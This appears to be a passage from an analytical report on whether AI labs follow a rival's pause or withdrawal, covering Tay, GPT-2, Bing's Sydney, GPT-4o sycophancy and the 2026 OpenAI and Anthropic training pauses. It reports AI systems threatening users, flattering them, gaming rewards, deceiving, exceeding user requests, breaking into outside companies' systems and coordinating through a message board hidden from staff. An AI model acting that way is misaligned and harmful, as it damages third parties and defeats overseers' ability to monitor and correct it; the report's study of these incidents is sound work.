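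Anthropic explained its reasons more fully in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026). It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

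This argument assumes that the others would continue. If a pause at Anthropic led even one major rival to stop, the least careful developers might have less influence over the pace of development, and the case against pausing alone would be weaker. Anthropic's policy does list "example-setting" among the ways the company will promote higher standards across the industry, but the company evidently expects competitors to copy a good safeguard more readily than a pause. That is plausible, because they would give up less by adopting a safeguard.

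The same document contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
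| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and it did pause some training that summer.

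None of these commitments requires Anthropic to stop because a competitor has shut down a dangerous model, but a shutdown could trigger one of them. If the only other lab close to a highly capable model closed, Anthropic might be clearly in the lead and would then have to delay until it could show that the risk was contained. If several labs were close behind, one closure would not be enough. The second commitment could also take effect if the lab with the weakest precautions dropped out, leaving only competitors that had contained the risk. But that lab is probably the least likely to shut itself down. If a more careful lab closed, the careless one would remain, and Anthropic would have no new obligation to delay.

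## What rivals did after Bing Chat and other AI withdrawals before 2026

History offers some check on what labs' policies and economists' models suggest a company might do when a competitor stops. Between 2016 and 2025, several companies withdrew an AI product, or held one back, because of harm it did or might do. People who argue about warning shots cite Bing Chat more often than these cases, although Microsoft never shut it down. It is still useful here because four other developers were about to release chatbots or models when it went wrong, and each could have waited.

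### Bing Chat and Sydney

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list, and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft described only as more powerful than ChatGPT. In mid-March, Microsoft confirmed that the model was an early version of GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023).

Within days, testers were bringing out the Sydney persona, named after Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got the chatbot to reveal what looked like its confidential rules and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked what it thought of him, it called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". It told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, and then the message vanished. TIME's *The New AI-Powered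 Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* describes both examples. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1* includes others from the same week. The chatbot argued about whether the year was 2022 with a user who had asked where to see the new Avatar film, and it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler.

In the most famous conversation, on the evening of 14 February, the New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress, and it replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free. It later said that it loved Roose and told him repeatedly that he was unhappily married. When he changed the subject to garden rakes, it gave him advice on them and then returned to love. In his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Roose admitted that he had deliberately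 pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, and pointed out that it could only talk about hacking and propaganda, not carry them out. According to *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023), the Times published the conversation on 16 February.

Microsoft treated all this as feedback on a product. The company wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke it into a tone the designers had not intended. It also reported that 71 per cent of users' ratings of the chatbot's answers were positive. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that their conversation was "part of the learning process" and that the company might try limiting the length of chats.

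Microsoft limited Bing Chat to 50 turns per day and 5 per session on 17 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). A turn was one question and one reply. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Some users complained, and within days the company began to relax the cap.

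| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

Microsoft announced the first increase in Bing Chat's limits in *The new Bing and Edge*, which said that many users wanted longer chats back and promised further increases. Digital Trends reported the March increase to 10 turns, Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* covered the increase to 15, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) covered the increase to 20. In six weeks, Microsoft had quadrupled the limits it set in February. It also dropped the waiting list in May.

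A cap on use is one of the mildest of the five kinds of correction that O'Brien and colleagues listed. Microsoft's cap meant giving up some long conversations for a few weeks during a free preview.

### Four releases in eight days

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). Anthropic released its first Claude model the same day. Baidu, the Chinese search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot on 16 March. On 21 March, less than five weeks after Roose's column, Google began opening its chatbot, Bard, to the public in Britain and the United States.

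All four companies had made their plans before Sydney became famous, so their releases don't show that the field sped up in response to the alarm. On 6 February, the day before Bing's launch, Google's chief executive announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) that Bard would reach the public "in the coming weeks". A day later, Baidu said that it would finish internal testing in March, according to Reuters' *Baidu to finish testing ChatGPT-style project 'Ernie Bot' in March; stocks rally* (2023). OpenAI had been working on its plan for releasing GPT-4 since the previous August. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes several months of closed testing with partner companies.

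So the Sydney incident did not cause these releases. Any effect it had on timing would have been a delay or a cancellation, and there is no sign of either. Baidu and Google both kept to their announced schedules. A short delay at OpenAI or Anthropic would be harder to detect, because neither had promised a date.

Baidu's experience shows the pressure on companies to release chatbots quickly. Its shares rose by about 15 per cent in Hong Kong when it gave a date for finishing its tests. At the unveiling, chief executive Robin Li admitted that Ernie Bot was not perfect and said Baidu was presenting it because demand was high, according to LBC's *Chinese tech firm Baidu unveils AI chatbot to rival ChatGPT* (2023). He showed a recording where many had expected a live demonstration, and the shares fell. *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) put the loss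 in value at $3 billion. Investors had welcomed the promise of a chatbot soon, and were disappointed by the one they saw, so it would have been hard to persuade them to accept a delay on safety grounds.

Google may have copied a safeguard from Microsoft. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), Bard's launch post, mentions a cap on the number of exchanges in a dialogue, to keep conversations "helpful and on topic". Microsoft had introduced a very similar cap a month earlier to fix Bing Chat. But the post doesn't mention Bing, and Google had been testing its own conversational models for years, so its engineers could have learned separately that long dialogues go wrong.

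OpenAI differs from the other three labs because Sydney ran on its model. It released GPT-4 more widely while Microsoft was still limiting chats. This need not have been reckless if the fault lay in what Microsoft had done with the model. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing’s chatbot can tell us about AI risk* describes this as likely, arguing that Bing's post-training, which was meant to make the model a polite assistant, had gone badly. Gwern suspected that Microsoft had skipped most of the post-training in a rush. The other labs could therefore think it unlikely that their models shared the defect.

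According to the same post, Bing was evidence that companies in a race may release products before they are ready, but it didn't show how they would handle a really dangerous system, because the chatbot couldn't do much harm and companies have more reason to be careful as the possible harm grows. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, disagreed about Bing's significance. He told TIME that "Sydney is a warning shot" and that systems of this type would eventually threaten humanity's existence. Whether or not he was right, the other developers did not act as though it was a warning.

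Bing Chat is therefore fair evidence that labs will not drop a planned release because a competitor's product has behaved alarmingly without hurting anyone. But Microsoft kept the chatbot running, so the case doesn't show how rivals would respond to a shutdown. If Microsoft had closed it in February and published a reason that applied to GPT-4, OpenAI, at least, would have faced a much harder decision about releasing GPT-4 in March.

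### The letter that asked everyone to stop

On 22 March 2023, the day after Bard opened, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The labs were to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit.

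More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No major lab announced a pause, and the institute conceded in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that none had happened. On the letter's anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Musk incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, in the month the letter appeared.

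OpenAI had just finished one very large model that spring and was not ready for the next, which could easily be mistaken for restraint. Sam Altman said at an MIT event in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, which sounded consistent with the letter's wording. At the same event, however, he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, and OpenAI went on developing products around GPT-4. At least one lab, Google, did roughly what the letter had asked it not to do within the six months. It said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

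The letter's failure is weaker evidence about shutdowns than it may seem, because the letter asked every lab to stop together and none offered to go first. Executives could sign it without giving up much, so their signatures taught rivals nothing about what their labs were prepared to sacrifice. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom" that kept their executives from halting. His explanation fits both games in the two-lab example, because a lab would have carried on in 2023 whether it would have matched a competitor's pause or exploited it.

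Aguirre saw a flurry of regulatory activity in the following year, but none of the measures he listed required a lab to pause. Italy's order against ChatGPT, the only one that took a leading chatbot offline that spring, mainly concerned personal data and applied only there.

### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft had reacted much more strongly to Tay, an earlier chatbot that it launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in casual conversation aimed at young Americans. Users soon got Tay to post racist and abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, apologised and said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate such attacks. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It posted a stream of nonsense, and Microsoft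 removed it for good.

Microsoft shut down Tay in March 2016 and publicly explained why, but competitors ignored the shutdown. On 12 April, less than three weeks later, Facebook opened its Messenger service to chatbots made by other companies. Google announced its Assistant in May. Microsoft itself presented tools for building chatbots at a conference on 30 March, and in December it released a successor to Tay, Zo, which avoided political subjects.

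Competitors had a decent excuse for carrying on after Microsoft withdrew Tay. Many of the bots on Messenger followed scripts for tasks such as ordering flowers, so their makers could learn little about their own products from Tay's weakness. Microsoft had also given up an experiment that earned it no money and was embarrassing it more every hour. Almost any company would have withdrawn Tay in that position, so the decision was weak evidence of deeper worry.

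Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained it on a large collection of papers, textbooks and reference works, and it could write summaries and encyclopedia articles. Scientists quickly found that it also produced fluent, authoritative-sounding nonsense, including invented papers credited to real researchers. Meta removed the public demonstration on 17 November, but anyone could still download the model's weights.

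OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after Meta withdrew its Galactica demo. ChatGPT also made up facts and references, and OpenAI warned in its launch post that the model sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. OpenAI released it anyway because it judged that people would still find it useful. It also presented ChatGPT as a research preview that would make mistakes, whereas Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, who need accuracy above all.

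The public response to ChatGPT then changed the behaviour of nearly every competitor, which no withdrawal had done. Large technology companies had kept similar systems private while they tried to make them safer, as TIME described, but they rushed to market after ChatGPT. Google, the clearest example, had a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, in 2021 but announced a public product based on it only after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted one. In hindsight, these companies' caution looks like a norm that held while everyone followed it. ChatGPT's popularity gave them both evidence of demand and a competitor to fear, whereas a withdrawal gives rivals evidence of danger but also a chance to take customers.

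### GPT-2 and the attempt to set an example

The best early evidence that restraint can spread comes from OpenAI. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), which could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. Researchers at the time usually published their models in full. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, saying people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and hoped it would start a discussion about publication norms.

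The company then released larger versions in May and August, while partners studied how people might misuse them. It published the full model on 5 November 2019, nearly nine months after the announcement, and said that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost no revenue, because it had sold nothing based on GPT-2, but it lost some goodwill when many researchers accused it of seeking publicity or of making its work impossible to check.

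Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. In its August update, OpenAI said it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet released a full-size model. It named Hugging Face as one team that had adopted staged release, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, working together, as another. The latter team had built Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news, and at first gave the largest version only to researchers who applied.

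In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who would later call Sydney a warning shot, announced that he had built his own copy of GPT-2 and would publish it. He changed his mind after discussions with OpenAI staff and others. In a post explaining his decision, he still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he argued that a lab trying to be careful should not be immediately undercut, because one day the danger might be real. This is nearly ideal evidence that one developer's restraint can spread to another, since Leahy faced no order, had suffered no incident, and gave OpenAI's example as his reason. However, his copy turned out to be clearly weaker than the original, so he gave up less than he had first thought.

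Other developers did not hold back for long. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's update, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a model the same size as OpenAI's full version. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000 and argued that withholding the model protected nobody, since people with so few resources could build it. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, CTRL. OpenAI withheld its full version for 11 weeks after the Brown release, although anyone could already download a similar model.

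OpenAI withheld GPT-2 at first, and other groups copied its method of release. Nobody stopped training larger models, and Nvidia announced one with 8.3 billion parameters that August. The groups that followed OpenAI were also mostly academics and small companies who knew people there, could talk to them, and had little money at stake. Even so, the episode counts against the view that other developers will always carry on as before. It also shows that a voluntary norm is fragile when one developer's refusal to follow it is enough to make the product available to everyone.

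### The flattering GPT-4o

By 2025 OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, so withdrawing a model affected far more people than before. On 24 and 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users noticed almost immediately that the model praised whatever they said, including foolish business ideas and, in one widely shared example, a decision to stop taking medication. Developers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished within days.

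OpenAI published two explanations, the second of them detailed. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and the new reward weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and trials with small groups of users had looked good. A few expert testers had said that the model's manner felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called a mistake. It promised to treat such problems as a reason to block future launches.

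This account was very useful to competitors, since any lab that trained on user ratings could check for the same effect. But no rival withdrew a model. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models on the day the rollback began, and Meta launched a separate app for its AI assistant the day after. Google updated Gemini in early May, and Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported some sycophancy in all the models tested, including its own, except for OpenAI's o3. Rivals could deal with the problem without stopping. They could change a reward or add a test while keeping their products on sale, and outsiders would not have seen the change. Anthropic had published research on sycophancy in 2023, so it knew of the problem before the rollback. OpenAI itself gave up little, because it replaced an update a few days old with the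 previous version, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

### Facial recognition in June 2020

The withdrawal of facial recognition software in 2020 looks much more like a shutdown that spread. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. On 10 June Amazon announced that it would bar police from using its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for one year. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

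Amazon and Microsoft each limited a product within three days of IBM leaving the market, and neither was under a government order. Amazon had resisted two years of requests from civil liberties groups and some of its employees and shareholders to stop selling to police. If Amazon and Microsoft acted because IBM had, this would be the strongest example before 2026 of one company's AI withdrawal leading rivals to pull back.

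But the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May came first, and by early June millions of Americans were protesting against police violence and racism. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had already found that three companies' systems for guessing a person's sex, including IBM's and Microsoft's, were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft responded by improving their software, and changed what they sold to police only when policing had become the main political subject in the country.

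The companies' statements support the same conclusion. Krishna addressed his letter to sponsors of a police reform bill that Democrats introduced the same day, and most of it was about policing. Amazon did not mention IBM in its short statement. It said that Congress seemed ready to regulate the technology and that a year might give lawmakers enough time. Amazon's silence about IBM proves little, because companies do not like to admit that they are following a competitor, but its reference to Congress suggests a separate motive.

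An earlier episode helps to separate the effect of a competitor's example from that of the protests. In December 2018, Google announced that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. There were no mass protests then, and Amazon went on selling to police for another 18 months. When IBM left the market during mass protests, Amazon acted in two days. This suggests that the protests influenced Amazon more than IBM's example did, though the comparison isn't perfect because Google was declining to enter a market and IBM was leaving one.

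IBM's letter probably affected when Amazon and Microsoft acted. Once one well-known supplier had acted, journalists and campaigners could ask each of the others why it had not, and Smith gave Microsoft's answer in a public interview. Without the letter, Amazon and Microsoft might have waited for Congress to act or for the protests to fade, though nobody outside the companies can say how likely that was.

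None of the three companies gave up much. Facial recognition brought IBM little revenue. Smith said that Microsoft had not been selling it to American police departments, so his promise affected only future sales. Amazon had few known police customers, and it still let organisations searching for missing children and trafficking victims use Rekognition.

The specialist firms that already supplied much of the face-matching software used by American police, including NEC of Japan and Idemia of France, stayed in the market. Clearview AI, which had built a search engine from billions of photographs copied from the internet, said it would continue to serve law enforcement. A police department that lost access to Rekognition could therefore buy a similar product elsewhere. The companies that stayed depended on police sales, which were a minor business for those that withdrew. Frontier labs such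 as OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the specialists because they have no other business to fall back on, while Google and Microsoft still have other businesses, as they did in 2020.

The limits outlasted the protests. Congress passed no law in the year Amazon had allowed, and in May 2021 the company extended its moratorium indefinitely. Microsoft also kept its restriction, and in 2024 it barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's record is more mixed. In 2023 it won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British government that included face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and was not for mass surveillance. Critics thought IBM had returned to the facial recognition business and was just describing it more narrowly.

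On the four-step scale, Amazon and Microsoft made a partial pause, which is the furthest that any rival moved in these cases.

| Case | What the company gave up, and for how long | What others did | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | A free chatbot, permanently | Facebook and Google launched chatbot products within two months | No change |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publication of the full model, for nearly nine months | Some groups staged or withheld their releases; others published models as large | Copying a safeguard, by some |
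| Facial recognition, 2020 | IBM's general-purpose product, with a narrower contract from 2023 | Amazon and Microsoft limited police sales; specialists carried on | Partial pause by two companies; no change among specialists |
| Galactica, 2022 | A public demonstration, permanently | OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days later | No change |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Long conversations, under a cap that Microsoft eased within days | OpenAI, Anthropic, Baidu and Google released products as planned | No change, or at most a copied safeguard at Google |
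| GPT-4o, 2025 | An update a few days old, permanently | Alibaba, Meta, Google and Anthropic released new products | No visible change |

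## What rivals did when labs paused or withheld models in 2026

In the cases before 2026, companies gave up side products, recent updates or a few features. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some training of their most advanced models, which their businesses depend on. Neither company closed or permanently gave up a leading model, so nobody has yet seen how rivals would respond to a full shutdown. But several labs had comparable models that year, and each could see at least some of what the others had stopped.

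### Claude Mythos

Early in 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April it decided not to release the model to the public and gave access only to chosen organisations, which could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic was also worried about theft. It later said that Mythos was capable enough to interest well-resourced attackers, and that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Its product teams stopped developing most new features in the meantime.

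OpenAI planned a staggered release for a model that month, starting with a small group of users. It may have been copying Anthropic, but in February it had already opened a programme that gave vetted security specialists extra access. Anthropic's decision might have made OpenAI more careful, or just made a restricted launch easier to explain.

In its cybersecurity action plan that April, OpenAI predicted that such abilities would soon spread beyond a few American labs, because "techniques spread, competitors adapt, research gaps narrow".

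The public waited about two months for a safer version, Fable 5, which had filters to block requests for malware and similar help. Anthropic released it in June, and the company's head of product management, Dianne Penn, said Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5, which lacked those filters, went only to selected partners.

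By early August OpenAI had a model, Astra, that it thought might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Withholding Mythos had given defenders some time and may have encouraged OpenAI to release its models more cautiously, but it hadn't stopped OpenAI from building one with similar skills. On the four-step scale, OpenAI at most copied a safeguard, as some developers had done after OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

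### The Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's agents had also entered four other services, which the company did not name. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about. Nolan reported that Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI brought in, concluded that the agents were chasing high scores and had no longer-term scheme.

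Anthropic searched its own records instead of blaming OpenAI's carelessness, as rivals could easily have done. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close watch on agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring". On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests, but its search had missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth case, from January, while collecting material for the evaluator METR in August, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

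About a week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Google was slower to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, confirming it only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

The labs' similarities went beyond their training methods. The startup Irregular ran the tests at both Meta and Google, and its spokesperson said the Meta case involved a test environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. To the extent that this was the cause, each lab could fix the environment and carry on. But Anthropic also blamed its models for ignoring evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

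Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the investigation. A source told Axios that the break-in had begun a broader change in how the labs thought about building larger models safely. At this point, though, OpenAI had announced the incident but no pause, so Anthropic was responding to the incident.

### OpenAI's August pause

On 5 August, at the same security conference, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Two days later OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at this level can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

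OpenAI had committed to something like the August slowdown in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. The slowdown is therefore some evidence that a lab will keep an inconvenient promise. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI had two separate reasons to slow down.

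In a 186-page report published on 14 August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards it described. On 18 August OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company said a significant number of Astra jobs would remain paused until they met the new security rules. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

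A rival that learned of the two-week pause on 18 August could hardly have joined it, because OpenAI described it in the past tense. The Chinese newswire Cailian Press (财联社), in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), inferred that it had begun at least two weeks earlier. Liu (刘, 2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported Altman as saying that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. Competitors therefore had no reason to expect OpenAI's next product to be late.

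### Whether Anthropic followed OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed its own pause of several weeks in a post dated 31 August. It had resumed most reinforcement learning by then, although some higher-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better monitor.

Anthropic almost certainly did not copy the pause OpenAI announced on 18 August. Anthropic's statement came only 13 days later, when its own pause of several weeks was already mostly over, so that pause must have started before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's comments on 5 and 7 August could have influenced Anthropic, but it said it was responding to its own incidents, the first three of which it had reported in July.

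So Anthropic had probably already paused some training when it argued in its 14 August report that a pause was unnecessary. This was not a contradiction, because the report was about whether its most capable models needed a general pause, and Anthropic had closed only some training environments. Still, readers of the report would have thought Anthropic was carrying on as normal. OpenAI's announcement may have made Anthropic more willing to disclose a pause it had already made.

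OpenAI had more influence through the details it published. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's account of the break-in made clear that Anthropic should strengthen the closed environments themselves. It also used the account to test its own models. Researchers deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated, or could have, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face break-in. The model tried to escape and attack other companies' simulated systems. None of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree in those simulations.

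In the earlier example, Lab A could persuade Lab B to stop by publishing a test that B's model then failed. Anthropic ran a similar test, and its public models did fairly well. This result gave the company some reason to resume training, although it warned that cheating in training was not the only cause of such behaviour. A lab that publishes good evidence may therefore help a rival decide that it can safely continue.

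Anthropic's post also described two earlier interruptions. In February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after it saw the model gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. If rivals first heard of these interruptions on 31 August, they could not have followed Anthropic's example at the time.

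### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, within two months of announcing that Astra might have reached the Critical level. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in ways nobody had asked them to. Within about a day it said it had paused training its latest models, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported.

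OpenAI later gave another cause for the pause. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 2 September. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted less than a week counted from the announcement, or up to four weeks if OpenAI stopped soon after 2 September.

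OpenAI resumed training three weeks before the public learned of it on 23 October. A rival that had paused to match OpenAI could have stayed paused for those three weeks while OpenAI trained. Few labs would take that risk without a way to check whether the other lab was still paused, which supports the view that restraint depends on what the labs have arranged beforehand.

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. The Associated Press called the decision a delay. If OpenAI abandoned this version for good, the decision was the closest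 thing to a shutdown in 2026, because the company gave up a nearly finished model over its behaviour.

No other leading lab announced that it was withholding a model in response. Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Competitors had little reason to treat OpenAI's decision as a warning about their own models, since OpenAI had presented it as one model failing to meet a standard and released a successor within about two months.

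### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym quoted, he wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller-scale research continued.

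By 5 December no other leading lab had announced a similar delay. It is too soon to conclude much from this, because a company would need more than five days to decide whether to postpone a training run. Anthropic had again begun its pause before telling anyone, so for most of November its rivals were making their own plans without knowing that it had stopped.

The main stops of the year, and what other labs did about them, were as follows.

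| What the lab stopped | When it resumed | How other labs responded |
|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public | June, with a safer version | OpenAI planned a staggered release |
| August: OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning and held back its largest run | After two weeks for the first part; OpenAI gave no date for the largest run | Anthropic had probably already paused some training because of its own incidents |
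| August: Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Mostly by 31 August | No other lab announced a pause in response |
| September: OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | 1 October for reinforcement learning | No other lab announced a pause in response |
| September: OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Anthropic released a new model in November |
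| November: Anthropic delayed pretraining | Planned for January | No matching delay by 5 December |

### The labs that announced no pause

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI announced no training pause in response. When Anthropic disclosed its pause, Nolan described it as only the second leading lab to do so. The Associated Press timeline that ABC News published at the end of September included incidents at Google and Meta but no pause at either. These two labs are particularly informative because their models had also broken into other companies, so they had a similar fault to investigate as well as OpenAI's example, and still did not publicly stop training.

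Google and Meta may have paused privately. Anthropic's pause went unreported for weeks, and outsiders could not easily have detected one at Google or Meta. But a secret pause would do little to encourage a third lab to stop.

Rival labs' leaders were more willing to support rules for everyone. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body to test frontier models, as Siegler noted. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Hassabis, Altman and Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown on the day he made it. None of the three announced that day that his company would stop anything. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

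No leading Chinese lab announced a pause either, and some of the Chinese coverage was sceptical. Cailian Press called OpenAI's August statement the latest fashion in American AI for showing off a model's capabilities. Liu reported that some internet users suspected marketing. Others wondered whether labs would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders can't tell whether safety was the real reason. A competitor who believed either explanation would learn almost nothing about how dangerous its own models were.

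Pachocki, at OpenAI, also expected others to continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he told reporters in August the company had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". At the same briefing, he called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across labs and countries.

### How much the pauses slowed the field

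The releases of October and November suggest that the pauses did not slow the field much, and so do METR's measurements. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

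These figures rule out a long stop across the field, but not a small delay. At that rate, time horizons grow by about 9 per cent in two weeks, so even if every lab had stopped all its work for that long, METR would have had trouble detecting it in a trend based on occasional releases. OpenAI paused only part of its training, so the effect was probably smaller still. METR also tested public models, whereas some of the stops affected models that nobody outside the labs had used yet. Any effect of Anthropic's November delay would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

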